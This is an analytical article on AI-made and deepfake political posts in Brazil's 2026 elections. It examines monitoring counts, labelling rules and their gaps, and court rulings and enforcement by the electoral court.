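The totals give only a range for how many deepfakes had no label. Outside the official accounts there were about 695 posts, of which 525 were deepfakes and 474 had no label. Those two numbers add up to 999, which is 304 more than the number of posts, so at least 304 posts must have been unlabelled deepfakes. Counting official accounts too, the maximum is 503. Between 55% and 91% of all deepfakes therefore had no label, compared with 60% of all posts. Deepfakes probably did go unlabelled more often than other posts, but these figures don't prove it.

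Of the 75 unlabelled posts from official accounts, at most 29 were deepfakes. At least 46 were other synthetic content, such as AI-made pictures, and posting these without a label may not have been an offence.

These unlabelled shares, including the final 57%, are probably too low, because AI-made posts are easier to find when they carry a label.

### How a label gets onto a post

Brazil's rules require whoever is responsible for campaign material made or altered with AI to say so explicitly and prominently, and to name the technology used, according to Meta's *Inteligência Artificial*, a guide to the 2026 elections on Facebook and Instagram that the TSE hosts. The form of the notice depends on the medium, according to TRE-MT's slides on the 2024 rules. An audio clip must open with the notice. A still image needs a visible mark and a mention in its audio description, a video needs both a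 spoken and a visible notice, and printed material needs a notice on each page that uses AI-made content.

Whether a post carries a notice depends entirely on the author, who may forget it, not know about the rule or prefer to say nothing. A notice can also be hard to find if it comes at the end of a long caption, since many people will watch the video without opening the text.

Platforms can also ask the person posting to disclose AI use. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses "social issues, elections or politics" as the ad's category, then marks its image, video or audio as digitally created or altered. Meta shows an "AI info" label near the line that identifies the ad as paid or electoral, and adds this disclosure to its public Ad Library. TikTok has a similar switch for ordinary posts.

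This kind of switch still relies on advertisers being honest, though Meta refuses an ad if it finds that the advertiser has broken the labelling rules, and may penalise repeat offenders. Meta asks advertisers to disclose photorealistic material, but Brazil's electoral rules cover more than that. A campaign that followed only Meta's instructions could therefore break the court's rules by running an AI-made cartoon of a candidate without a notice.

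Platforms can label posts automatically, without the author's cooperation. Many AI generators write a record into the file's metadata stating that AI produced it. When someone uploads the file, the platform reads the record and adds a label. Meta may label unpaid posts this way if people made them with its own AI tools, or if it detects such a record in files from other companies' tools.

Detection is the weak point of automatic labelling. An open-source generator run at home can produce files with no record of their AI origin, and ordinary editing software may drop that record when saving a new version. Google also hides a watermark called SynthID in the pixels of the images and videos its generators make. The watermark can survive changes that destroy the file record, but it only leads to a label if the platform checks for it. Automatic labelling can also flag a genuine photograph because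 a designer used an AI tool to remove a lamp post.

### What happens when someone reposts a clip

Suppose a campaign posts an AI-made video on Instagram with "made with AI" in the caption, and Instagram adds its own label after finding a record of AI use in the file. A supporter saves the video and sends it to a WhatsApp group, and someone in the group uploads it to Facebook. The caption and Instagram's label stay with the original post, and WhatsApp has probably removed the record while compressing the file, so Facebook has no record to read. The video now has no label, although nobody tried to hide that it was made with AI.

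A notice inside the picture itself would have survived all this. How well each kind of label holds up depends on what people do with the post:

| What someone does | Notice in the caption | Notice inside the picture | Platform's own label | Record in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the platform's share button | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Downloads the clip and uploads it elsewhere | Lost | Stays | Lost, unless the new platform detects AI again | Often lost |
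| Films or records the screen | Usually lost | Usually stays | Usually lost | Lost |
| Crops the picture | Stays only if they copy the text | May be lost | Lost, unless the platform detects AI again | Often lost |

If VigIA collected both copies of the campaign's video, it presumably recorded one labelled post from an official account and one unlabelled post from an ordinary user. Some of the 474 unlabelled posts from outside official accounts may also be copies of labelled originals. Part of the difference in labelling between campaigns and everyone else could therefore come from campaigns posting originals and supporters posting copies. Checking this would mean tracing each clip back to its first appearance, which is slow even when the original is still online.

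### What counted as a label

Bezerra says the 371 labelled posts were identified as made or altered with AI, but doesn't explain what VigIA accepted as identification. It's unclear, for example, how VigIA counted posts where the author didn't disclose the use of AI but Meta added its label automatically. If VigIA counted them as labelled, the 67% overstates how often official accounts disclosed their use of AI themselves. If it counted them as unlabelled, the 549 include posts that carried a warning.

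The count of labelled posts also depends on smaller choices. A researcher has to decide whether to count a hashtag such as #IA as a label, or the logo that some generators leave in a corner, or a line of text too small to read on a phone. The date of the check can also affect the count, since a campaign may add a notice after someone complains. These choices could easily move the 57% figure by several points, but they are unlikely to turn that majority into a small minority.

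A post made with AI can lack a label without breaking the rules. TRE-MT's slides list uses of AI that need no notice, including adjustments that improve image or sound quality, logos and other graphic elements of a campaign's identity, and familiar campaign montages that put a candidate and supporters into one photograph. VigIA, however, confirmed any post that AI had made or altered, so the 75 unlabelled official posts could include legal ones, such as a portrait that a designer had cleaned up with AI. Bezerra writes that all 549 unlabelled posts lacked the "required" notice, which is probably too strong. Voters' jokes about Lula probably don't all count as campaign material, either.

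### From 37 posts in August to the final count

A Crítica reported on 10 September that at least 37 of the 282 posts VigIA had confirmed from its August batch, or 13%, were unlabelled AI-made posts on the official accounts of candidates and parties. By 28 September the number had risen from that first figure to 75, so official accounts published only 38 of the next 638 confirmed posts without a label, or 6%.

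A Crítica does not say how many AI-made posts official accounts labelled in August, so it is impossible to tell whether campaigns labelled a larger share of their posts in September or whether fewer official posts happened to reach the reviewers. Its wording could also mean that the 37 posts were all the AI-made posts VigIA had found on those accounts, in which case none had a label. If campaigns did label a larger share in September, they may have taken more care once the official campaign was under way, or after Lupa drew attention to the 37 posts.

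Across posts of all kinds, the share without an AI label was 60% on 28 September, fell to 54% by 24 October, according to The Rio Times, and rose to 57% by the end. These totals are cumulative, so the share varied more among the batches of posts added between counts.

| Posts confirmed | Number | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 September | 920 | 549 (60%) |
| Between 28 September and 24 October | 503 | About 220 (44%) |
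| After 24 October | 1,140 | About 690 (61%) |

The last batch reversed most of the apparent improvement in labelling in the October figure. The swing may reflect the order in which VigIA worked through its backlog more than how people behaved.

Finding out whether campaigns went on labelling two-thirds of their AI-made posts would require a breakdown of the final count by publisher. It can't be worked out from the September rates. If official accounts still left 33% of their posts unlabelled and everyone else 68%, official accounts would have to make up about 32% of the final count to produce the overall unlabelled share of 57%. But if September's deepfake rates of 13% for official accounts and 76% for everyone else still held, official accounts would have to make up about 49% of the count to produce the final deepfake share of about 45%. Both can't be true, so at least one of the September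 rates had changed by November. The finding that campaigns left a third of their AI-made posts unlabelled is therefore established only as of September.

### Who can be held responsible

Tardáguila stressed that the 37 posts came from known publishers with a duty to voters, not from anonymous accounts. A campaign also has a known address and usually a lawyer, and it can correct a post within minutes. Because it has asked for voters' trust, its silence about a doctored picture is harder to excuse than a stranger's.

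Although these publishers were known, A Crítica doesn't name the candidates or parties behind the 37 posts or include a reply from any of them, and Bezerra doesn't do so for the 75. Readers can't tell whether 75 campaigns each forgot a label once or five campaigns ignored the rule all the time. The second problem would be much easier to fix.

Before official campaigning began, another monitoring project, by the group Democracia em Xeque, did name parties. *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia* (Caniato, 2026) reported on 6 August that, by the group's figures, Lula's PT and Flávio Bolsonaro's PL shared the most AI-made images and videos. This is unsurprising, since they are the parties of the two main presidential candidates. The ranking covers both labelled and unlabelled material, and it doesn't show who was behind VigIA's 75 posts.

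Farrugia, the VigIA researcher, stressed instead that most of the deepfakes came from unofficial accounts, and that it is hard to find out who is behind an anonymous account or an avatar. Unofficial accounts are the larger problem by number. Official accounts published 14% of the unlabelled posts and 5% of the deepfakes, so if every candidate and party had labelled their AI posts and published no deepfakes, the September count would still have included 474 unlabelled posts and 525 deepfakes.

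Unknown profiles published about 248 posts, and ordinary users, many of whom presumably post under their own names, published far more. The number of these users is a bigger obstacle than their identity, because an authority would have to deal with hundreds of people who may each have posted one clip. Meta can remove unlabelled campaign material without knowing who posted it, but it first has to recognise the material as AI-made.

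The split between official and anonymous accounts may also be less clear, because a campaign that wants to use a deepfake has an obvious reason to let an unknown page publish it. VigIA's count of 29 official deepfakes could mean that campaigns passed their riskier material to others, or that they mostly avoided deepfakes and supporters made them for fun. Finding out which is true would require identifying who runs the unknown profiles.

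## How the numbers changed between the first round and the runoff

The Rio Times reported in November that deepfakes "rose sharply in the runoff". That could mean more deepfakes in total after 4 October than before it, more per day, or a larger share of the AI-made posts. The first-round campaign lasted 50 days and the runoff campaign 21, so if people had posted 500 deepfakes in each, the total would not have changed but the daily rate would have risen from 10 to about 24.

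VigIA's interim figures almost rule out a sharp rise in the total number. The daily rate or the share may have risen, but the figures don't prove either.

### The running totals

| Period covered, from 16 August | Reported on | Confirmed posts | Added since previous total | Added per day covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 26 August | 10 September | 282 | 282 | 26 |
| To 28 September | 1 October | 920 | 638 | 19 |
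| To 24 October | 24 October | 1,423 | 503 | 19 |
| To the end of October | 27 November | 2,563 | 1,140 | 163 |

The delay between the end of each period and its report ranged from none to almost a month, so plotting the counts by publication date would distort the trend. Press descriptions of the periods also vary. For example, Caniato wrote of more than 900 posts in two months, but VigIA had found them in 44 days.

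The total grew by 19 posts a day both up to 28 September and from then until the eve of the runoff. Political posting is unlikely to have been that steady with a national vote in the middle. More likely, the reviewers could confirm only about 19 posts a day, however many were published.

The 163 a day in the last row can't be a posting rate either, because that week began on voting day. Spread over the 34 days up to The Rio Times' report, the 1,140 posts come to about 34 a day, which is a plausible pace for reviewers who no longer had a campaign to follow.

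### Posting dates and confirmation dates

If someone posts a deepfake on 20 August, VigIA collects it in September, and a reviewer confirms it in November, the post belongs to the first round by posting date but first appears in the final total. If someone else uploads the same clip in October, the copy is a new post with an October date, so a rise during the runoff could include copies of first-round posts.

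Comparing the rounds by confirmation date probably overstates the growth in AI-made posting. VigIA confirmed 920 posts in the 44 days to 28 September, or 21 a day, and the other 1,643 in the 27 days from then to the runoff, or 61 a day, nearly three times the earlier rate. Many of the 1,643 probably came from the queue of 969 suspicious posts left over from September.

The table below shows estimated daily rates by posting date under two extreme assumptions about the queue. Both rows are also based on the assumptions that the last six days before the first round were like the previous 44, and that every remaining post dates from the runoff campaign.

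| What VigIA did with the 969 waiting posts | First round (50 days) | Runoff (21 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed them all and confirmed 95% | About 2,090 posts, 42 a day | About 475 posts, 23 a day |
| Analysed none of them | About 1,045 posts, 21 a day | About 1,520 posts, 72 a day |

So the daily number of AI-made posts might have almost halved after the first round, or more than tripled. The first row is probably closer to the truth, because the VigIA team had a month after the vote to work through the queue, and a final count is unlikely to have ignored half of what the team had collected by September. The runoff figures may also be slightly too high in both rows, since the study ran to the end of October and some posts probably date from after the vote.

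It would make sense for the number of AI-made posts to fall after the first round, because elections for Congress and the state assemblies have no runoff. Thousands of candidates stopped campaigning on 4 October and no longer had a reason to post AI-made adverts for themselves.

The clearest growth in the series came earlier, when VigIA went from collecting 29 suspicious posts a day in its first 11 days (314 in total) to 49 a day over the next 33 (1,627 in total). Collection usually happens sooner after posting than confirmation does, so the collection figures are a better guide to how much people were publishing. But the collectors may just have become better at searching.

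### How the deepfake share fell from 60% to 45%

According to A Crítica, most of the AI-made posts in the August batch were deepfakes. The deepfake share fell from 60% on 28 September to nearly 45% in the final count. Subtracting the 554 deepfakes in the September count from the final total of about 1,150 leaves about 596, or 36% of the 1,643 posts VigIA confirmed later. A fall from 60% to 36% is hard to reconcile with a sharp rise in deepfakes during the runoff.

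The order in which reviewers analyzed the posts is probably the best explanation for the fall in the deepfake share. If they checked deepfakes first, perhaps because a fake newscast is more urgent than a candidate's AI-drawn poster, the remaining posts would have been mostly other synthetic content. Confirming those posts in October and November would have lowered the deepfake share, even though they dated from before the first round.

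The queue must have been quite different if VigIA cleared it and deepfakes really did rise. At a confirmation rate of 95%, it would have produced about 917 confirmed posts. If 60% of those had been deepfakes, they would account for 552 of the 596 deepfakes found later. That would leave only 44 for the last days of the first round and the whole of the runoff, a sharp drop.

The AI labels offer some support for this. Labels were more common among the posts added between 28 September and 24 October, so VigIA may have been working through a lot of campaign material in those weeks, and that material contained few deepfakes. The evidence is weak because other accounts may also have started labelling more.

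A change of definition could have had the same effect. A Crítica described deepfakes as artificial pieces that simulate a real person's appearance, voice or identity. Three weeks later, Bezerra used the narrower definition, which requires false words or actions. An AI-made portrait of Lula staring at the camera fits A Crítica's description but might not fit Bezerra's. If VigIA had reclassified its earlier posts under a narrower definition in November, it would have had to move about 140 of the 554 September deepfakes into the other category to bring that batch down to 45%. A change of definition seems less likely than a change in the order of analysis. Journalists worded both descriptions, so the difference may only be one of phrasing.

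It is also possible that deepfakes' share of synthetic content really fell while their daily number rose. This could be true only if VigIA never analysed the September queue. Deepfakes would then have roughly doubled, from 13 a day to 25, while other synthetic content grew even faster. In that case, both the Rio Times' statement and the lower share would be right.

### How large the rise could have been

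Bezerra's article dates the 554 September deepfakes to before 28 September, so all of them belong to the first round. At most about 596 can date from the runoff, which would be only 8% more than in the first round and not a sharp rise. The increase could be larger only if VigIA reclassified a good number of the September deepfakes.

The daily rate of deepfakes could have risen to at most about 2.6 times its first-round level, from 11 a day (554 in 50 days) to 28 a day in the runoff (596 in 21 days). This maximum assumes that VigIA found no further deepfakes from the first round. The rate rose only if more than 340 of the 1,150 deepfakes date from the runoff.

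Two invented examples both add up to 2,563 posts and 1,150 deepfakes, and both are consistent with the September count, so readers can infer little from the totals about how the numbers changed between the first round and the runoff.

| Invented example | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes rise | 1,800 posts, 720 deepfakes (40%), 14 a day | 763 posts, 430 deepfakes (56%), 20 a day |
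| Deepfakes fall | 1,900 posts, 900 deepfakes (47%), 18 a day | 663 posts, 250 deepfakes (38%), 12 a day |

Posting dates would separate the two cases. Public posts on Facebook and Instagram show their dates, so VigIA's researchers could have sorted most of their material this way, and The Rio Times presumably based its statement on such a comparison. It is therefore reasonable to accept that there was some increase, but any figure much above 2.6 times as many deepfakes a day should be treated as a result of when the deepfakes were confirmed.

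### Why deepfakes might have risen

Going from a crowded election to a two-person race could have raised the deepfake share even if nobody made more deepfakes. In September, deepfakes made up 60% of all confirmed posts, but 76% of those from outside official accounts. If the number of official posts had halved after 4 October and everything else had stayed the same, the overall share would have risen to 67%. A drop of that size is plausible because most candidates were out of the campaign.

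Attacking an opponent is also more useful in a two-person race. In the first round, a deepfake that put voters off Lula might have sent them to a minor candidate. In the runoff, those voters could only choose Flávio Bolsonaro or cast no valid vote, so every successful attack on one man helped the other. Capoccia describes deepfakes of journalists coming from both camps.

The stakes were also higher in the runoff. Flávio Bolsonaro had led the first round by about two points, and roughly 8% of valid votes had gone to candidates who were now out, so supporters on both sides had good reason to think that a small shift could decide the presidency. If this drove the rise, attacks should have grown faster than jokes about the candidates, because people make jokes whether or not the race is close. Comparing the purposes of the posts in each round would be a fair way to test this.

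Easier tools explain much less of any increase between the rounds. Agência Brasil reported a 308% annual increase in AI-made fakes, but the midpoints of the two campaign periods are only about five weeks apart. At that rate, the daily number would have risen by about 15% between the rounds. A sharp rise would need another cause, unless a much better video generator became popular in October.

Closer monitoring is the hardest explanation to rule out. Lupa's earlier study with FAAP, summarised in the OECD entry, counted about 40 viral posts, or roughly one every four days. VigIA then confirmed 26 posts a day in its first 11 days, nearly a hundred times the earlier rate. The start of official campaigning explains some of that jump, but much of it must come from Lupa searching harder and counting posts that had not gone viral.

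A smaller version of the same effect could have occurred between the rounds. With fewer candidates to follow, the collectors could have spent more time on each and found deepfakes they would have missed in September. Press coverage of the earlier results may also have prompted more people to report suspicious clips. To rule out these explanations, VigIA would need to compare the two rounds using the same accounts and searches.

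Candidates and prosecutors were already watching the online campaign closely before the runoff began. *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026) reported more than 9,500 first-round court cases about disinformation and digital campaigning, nearly three times the 3,400 in the same period of 2022. These cases cover far more than AI, and they don't show whether scrutiny increased after 3 October.

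Some factors would have lowered the runoff figures. The TSE banned the posting of AI-modified content from 72 hours before each vote until 24 hours after it, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). The ban covered about a fifth of the runoff campaign but less than a tenth of the first-round one, so campaigns that obeyed it could post such content on a smaller share of days in the runoff. Capoccia also mentions technical faults on social media that briefly hid campaigns' material. If deepfakes increased despite the ban, ordinary users and anonymous accounts probably accounted for most of the increase, as they had for most deepfakes in September.

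## What the electoral court prohibited and how it was enforced

Brazil's rules on AI in election campaigns come from the TSE, which by law must issue its instructions for each election by 5 March of that year. The court introduced its main AI rules in February 2024, before that year's municipal elections, and added to them in March 2026. Both sets of rules applied to the posts that VigIA counted.

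### The labelling duty and the deepfake ban

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) requires a label on AI-made campaign material. Platforms must remove unlabeled posts immediately, either on their own initiative or by court order. The resolution also bans some material outright, even if it is labeled.

The electoral court banned fabricated or manipulated content of any kind that spreads notoriously false or out-of-context facts and could damage the fairness or integrity of the election. It separately banned deepfakes that harm or favour a candidacy, whether the person shown is real or fictitious.

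The deepfake paragraph is stricter than most summaries suggest. A campaign can't defend itself by showing that the person depicted agreed, because the ban applies "even with authorisation". The ban covers flattering clips as well as hostile ones. The paragraph also doesn't require that a clip could deceive anyone, and judges added a condition of that sort only in September 2026.

The deepfake paragraph covers only audio and video, so Campopiano's AI-made picture of a street cleaner seems to fall outside it, even though the cleaner is a fictitious person. A still picture like that can, however, break the labelling rule or the ban on fabricated falsehoods.

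The penalties are severe on paper. Breaking either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose the candidacy, or the office if already elected. Producing a video with false content about a party or candidate can also be a crime under the electoral code. A judge can fine the publisher even after the post is taken down. A companion resolution on electoral offences from the TSE (2026), however, treats illegal AI content as misuse of the media in every case, but as abuse of power only where the circumstances justify it.

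The labelling duty and both bans also apply to political content that people publish before official campaigning starts. The two best-documented disputes of 2026 concerned such content, in videos from June and July.

### What the court added in March 2026

The TSE's judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March. Its best-known addition is a blackout around each vote, during which no one may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Nunes Marques, who drafted the changes, said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical days.

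The blackout is easier to apply than the other rules because nobody has to decide whether a post is false or harmful, only whether it is new, made with AI and shows a public figure. Older deepfakes can stay up if they were legal to begin with. The blackout also doesn't cover an invented voter like Dona Maria, who is neither a candidate nor a public figure, so a new video of her on the eve of the vote would be prohibited only if it broke another rule.

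It is less clear how far these rules bind ordinary users. Richter described them as applying to candidates and parties. The blackout rule forbids the act without specifying whom it applies to. Another article protects opinions that voters post under an identifiable name, unless the voters offend a candidate's or party's honour or image, or spread claims they know to be false.

Since 2024, the court has also required platforms to act against serious falsehoods about the electoral process without waiting for a judge. Platforms also share liability with the publisher if they fail to remove unlabelled AI content immediately during the election period. The 2026 changes extended that liability to AI content that breaks any of the bans, and to copies. Once a platform knows that a court has ordered a post removed, it must also remove identical or nearly identical posts without a new order.

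Platforms must give candidates and parties a dedicated channel for complaints, and give advertisers a field for declaring AI use. Platforms must also draw up a compliance plan with deadlines and measurable indicators, and they can't be accredited to sell political promotion without one. A few of the new rules apply to AI services. For example, chatbots may not recommend a candidate, even if the user asks.

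If proving that a clip is AI-made is too technically difficult for the complainant, a judge may now shift the burden of proof to the publisher. The publisher must then show how and at what stages AI was used, and that the information is true. Electoral courts may also sign agreements with universities for expert help.

### A complaint about a football match

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy and ally of Lula, posted a video on Instagram in which "Lula's team" beats its political opponents at football. The players include realistic versions of Lula, Farias himself and Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias and organised crime. Farias had about 727,000 followers. The video had received 30,600 views and 283 shares, according to the Liberal Party's complaint.

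The party argued that the video was illegal early campaigning against Flávio Bolsonaro, made with AI and without a label, and that it came close to being a deepfake. It asked the TSE to have the video removed, stop Farias from reposting it, and warn other platforms in advance. It also wanted platforms to block copies by their hash, a short code computed from a file that software can use to recognise the same file.

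The judgment, the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), records no reply from Farias, but the judge in charge, André Mendonça, addressed the obvious defence that the video was a joke. He wrote that satire, sporting metaphors and exaggeration are a normal part of politics and don't by themselves justify intervention. But the video showed realistic images of real people with no clear notice that they were artificial. He didn't think the images were crude enough to be obviously fictional, and he noted that people often watch short videos without context or much attention.

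Mendonça gave Farias and Instagram 24 hours to remove the post, with a daily fine for Farias if he disobeyed. He also barred Farias from reposting the video without a clear label, so Farias could have reposted it with one.

The judge refused the hash blocking and the general warning to other platforms. He thought such broad measures might also affect legitimate criticism or journalists reporting on the dispute. If other people reposted the video, the party would have to come back with specific addresses or evidence of a coordinated campaign. The March rules let judges act against copies across platforms, but this judge chose not to, at least at that stage.

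The full court confirmed the order unanimously on 14 August, 62 days after the video appeared and two days before official campaigning began. Mendonça issued the original order earlier, but the judgment doesn't include the dates of that order, the complaint or the removal. The most important delay, from posting to removal, could therefore have lasted from a few days to about two months.

Another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, agreed with the result but gave a stricter reason. In his view, leaving out the label and making someone appear to say words they never said are each illegal, even if the clip is flattering or could not mislead voters. By that reasoning, the video would have been illegal even with a label. The wording of the deepfake paragraph supports him, since it has no exception for labelled clips.

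### The avatar at the party convention

The same disagreement arose in the year's most prominent case. On 25 July Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, addressed the Liberal Party's national convention as an AI-generated avatar with a synthesised voice and endorsed his son, according to *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* (Ribeiro, 2026). The avatar also got around a ban on his communication, according to *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

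A literal reading of the 2024 ban went against the party, because the video recreated a living person's face and voice to favour a candidacy, and his consent was no defence. The party's strongest argument was that the video did not lie about whom he supported. *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake* (Santos, 2026) describes the question in the case as whether such a video is illegal even without deceit.

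Within days of the convention, Nunes Marques and Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice handling Bolsonaro's sentence, had taken opposite views of the video, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. The newspaper also noted that the March rules were written without AI videos at party conventions in mind. On 25 August, Mendonça proposed a legal test for AI in campaigning, according to Ribeiro (2026) in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*.

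On 1 September, 38 days after the convention, the court voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. The judges reasoned that the video was made for a private event before his candidacy was official, and was not a political advert for the public, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). In a separate five-to-two vote, they defined a deepfake as AI-made or AI-manipulated content with a degree of realism that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person.

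The realism requirement was new. Most of the judges held that a deepfake must be realistic and believable, Coura (2026) reported in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*. The clip must be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, and the ban applies only to electoral propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). The majority followed Nunes Marques, according to Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito*.

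The reason for letting the party off is not very convincing. The date can't fully explain it, because the AI rules also apply before the campaign, and the court had just confirmed the removal of Farias's video from June. The difference must lie mostly in the audience, since Farias posted on a public Instagram account while the avatar spoke at a party meeting. But a national convention that launches a presidential candidate is hardly private. Ribeiro called the avatar the most talked-about deepfake of the election.

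Ribeiro also wrote that the court had found that the video wasn't a deepfake, whereas AP attributed the decision to the kind of event, a convention. The difference matters for later cases, because a campaign could have used the avatar in a television advert if Ribeiro is right, but that would probably have been illegal if AP is.

### Satire, realism and VigIA's deepfakes

The AI articles contain no exception for satire, so any protection it has comes from judges. In Maranhão, for example, the regional electoral court ruled that a satirical clip using a crude deepfake was not illegal propaganda, partly because the clip didn't spread a known falsehood or clearly attack anyone's honour. The September definition fits that approach, because a crude clip can't pass for a genuine recording.

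In August Mendonça would have let Farias repost the football video with a label. The September definition may be stricter than his order on realistic fakes, including jokes. Under that definition, a realistic video of Flávio Bolsonaro in a match he never played seems to be a deepfake, and if it counts as electoral propaganda, a label doesn't make it legal. The definition may also be more lenient than the 2024 text on unconvincing fakes.

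Three electoral lawyers, Coura, Liz and Gomes, made a similar complaint about the rules themselves in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*. People used to make deepfakes by altering a genuine video. Generative AI can now produce the same result without one, so the lawyers argue that separating deepfakes from other AI-made content leads to inconsistent treatment of similar cases. If a campaign generates a lifelike video of its candidate planting a tree, the video is synthetic content, which the campaign may use with a label, but it also creates the image of a living person in order to favour a candidacy, which is forbidden.

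Fake endorsements are a much easier case. The TSE (2026) rejected the appeal of a candidate who had altered the images and voices of foreign public figures to make them seem to support him. The ban also covers content that favours a candidacy, so nobody had to show that the clips attacked an opponent. Fake endorsements, which were the campaign's most common use of AI according to Verificado, were therefore also one of its most clearly illegal uses.

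Some of the deepfakes in VigIA's count probably didn't meet the court's realism requirement, because VigIA didn't require them to be convincing. The court's definition also covers television and radio, where broadcasters had to set aside 14 minutes a day for short campaign adverts, according to AP. VigIA's count excludes broadcast adverts unless somebody also posted them online.

### What enforcement achieved

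The court's definition came late, 16 days into the campaign and 33 days before the first round. The ruling could affect more than 50 lawsuits, including cases about videos that simulated political support and polls that didn't exist, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

The 50 cases are far fewer than the 9,500 first-round cases that Spagnuolo reported, but many of the 9,500 had nothing to do with AI. The 50 were already open on 1 September and depended on the meaning of "deepfake". The number of AI complaints in the full campaign was presumably between 50 and 9,500.

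No public total seems to exist for the AI posts that courts ordered removed in 2026, the fines they imposed or any candidacies they cancelled over AI. It is also unknown how many of VigIA's 2,563 posts stayed online. A post could be counted even if nobody had complained about it, and researchers may have saved copies of posts that platforms later deleted.

Some of the missing information may exist in official records. The TSE's 2024 rules require a public database of its decisions on removing serious falsehoods about the electoral process, with a description of each post, the date of removal and how many people had engaged with it. Someone could match those entries with VigIA's list, but this would miss most ordinary attacks on candidates, because the database only has to cover falsehoods that affect the integrity of the election. It might not include a fake video of Lula insulting pensioners,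 for example.

Platforms removed some AI-made material, including Dona Maria's main accounts. The 2026 rule on copies would apply to the later reposts only if a court had first ruled against the original video. If a platform deletes an account under its own policies, there is no court order to extend to the copies.

In August 2026, Amnesty International tested Facebook's advert review with 15 adverts that contained disinformation, and the review missed more than half of them. Fifteen adverts are too few to give a precise failure rate, and recognising a false claim is a different task from noticing that AI made a picture. The result is still discouraging, because adverts should be easier to check than ordinary posts. Advertisers have to submit adverts to the company and pay for them, whereas ordinary posts are far more numerous and come without an advertiser's declaration.

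### Whether the rules can work

The most common doubt about court enforcement is that videos spread faster than judges can act. The Farias case supports this, since the video had tens of thousands of views before a judge stepped in. Appeals take much longer. The TSE (2026) cited as a precedent a May 2025 decision against a deepfake on Instagram, in a case from Pernambuco. That decision came about seven months after the 2024 municipal elections, from which the case dated.

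The court designed its rules so that most removals wouldn't have to wait for a final judgment. A single judge can order a post removed within 24 hours, and platforms must remove illegal AI content without an order. The blackout covers the days when a correction would come too late. The approach is reasonable, but most of it depends on platforms recognising the material.

Fernando Neisser, the electoral lawyer who considered Dona Maria plainly illegal, doubts that platforms can detect fakes. If users, courts and even the Federal Police struggle to identify one, he asked, "how can we expect Instagram to detect it?" He also objected that the rules focus on social media companies and place almost no duties on AI developers, The Rio Times reported. The March changes place some limits on AI services, such as forbidding them to create sexual images of candidates. But they don't require generators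 to add a watermark, which would do more to help platforms recognise campaign deepfakes.

The reversed burden of proof partly answers Neisser, because judges no longer have to find the traces of AI themselves. It works best against a campaign that has a lawyer and the original files, and does little about an anonymous account whose owner never appears in court.

The penalties are generally very hard to enforce against anonymous publishers. Candidates have reason to fear losing their candidacy, but candidates and parties published few of the deepfakes in VigIA's September count. For the rest, the practical remedy is to remove the post or the account. Under the TSE's 2026 rules, courts can remove an account if its owner is demonstrably fake or automated and it has repeatedly committed electoral crimes or spread serious falsehoods that a court has already recognised as such. A page that posts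 one very successful deepfake and then stops posting wouldn't meet that test. The rules address this gap mainly by making platforms liable.

The rules are even harder to enforce in private messages. The Rio Times lists WhatsApp and Telegram among the unresolved problems because so much political content circulates there. The resolution exempts messages that individuals exchange privately or in restricted groups from the rules on electoral propaganda. This is reasonable, since few people would want an electoral court supervising family chats, but it means that a deepfake that becomes illegal when someone posts it on Instagram can keep circulating in WhatsApp groups after Instagram removes it.

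Stronger enforcement would also increase the risk to legitimate speech. A platform that shares liability for leaving an illegal post up, but faces no comparable penalty for deleting a legal one, has a reason to delete whatever looks doubtful, which could easily include satire. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note by researchers from three digital-rights and research groups, describes the March changes as a mixture of important advances and problematic points.

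The court included some safeguards. Platforms that remove certain serious kinds of content without a court order, such as false claims about the voting machines, must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a judge to restore the post. Mendonça refused to have copies of the football video blocked automatically, which shows that at least one judge took the risk seriously. His refusal also left other people's copies online until the Liberal Party found them and gave the court their addresses.

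## How the count compares with other counts

The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a joint project of the research groups Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, also counted AI-made political posts in Brazil in 2026. It collected 413 between 1 January and the start of official campaigning. It published its report on 14 September and doesn't seem to have published a count for the campaign itself, so the two projects cover neighbouring periods. Balduino gives the last day of the Observatório's count as 16 August, when VigIA started, but Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA publicados* gives it as 15 August.

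| | Observatório, to mid-August | VigIA, 16 August to 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the team looked for | Political uses of AI, especially possible breaches of TSE rules | Political posts that might involve AI |
| What counts as a deepfake | AI manipulates a public figure's image or speech | A real person seems to say or do something they did not |
| Posts | 413 (1.8 a day) | 920 (21 a day) |
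| Without an AI label | 63% | 60% |
| Deepfakes | 81% | 60% |
| Humour or satire | 60% | About 25% |
| Showing Lula | 112 (27%) | 379 (41%) |
| Showing Flávio Bolsonaro | 57 (14%) | 190 (21%) |
| From politicians, candidates or parties | At least 35% | 24.5% |
| Largest platform | Instagram, 50% | Facebook, 72% (August batch only) |

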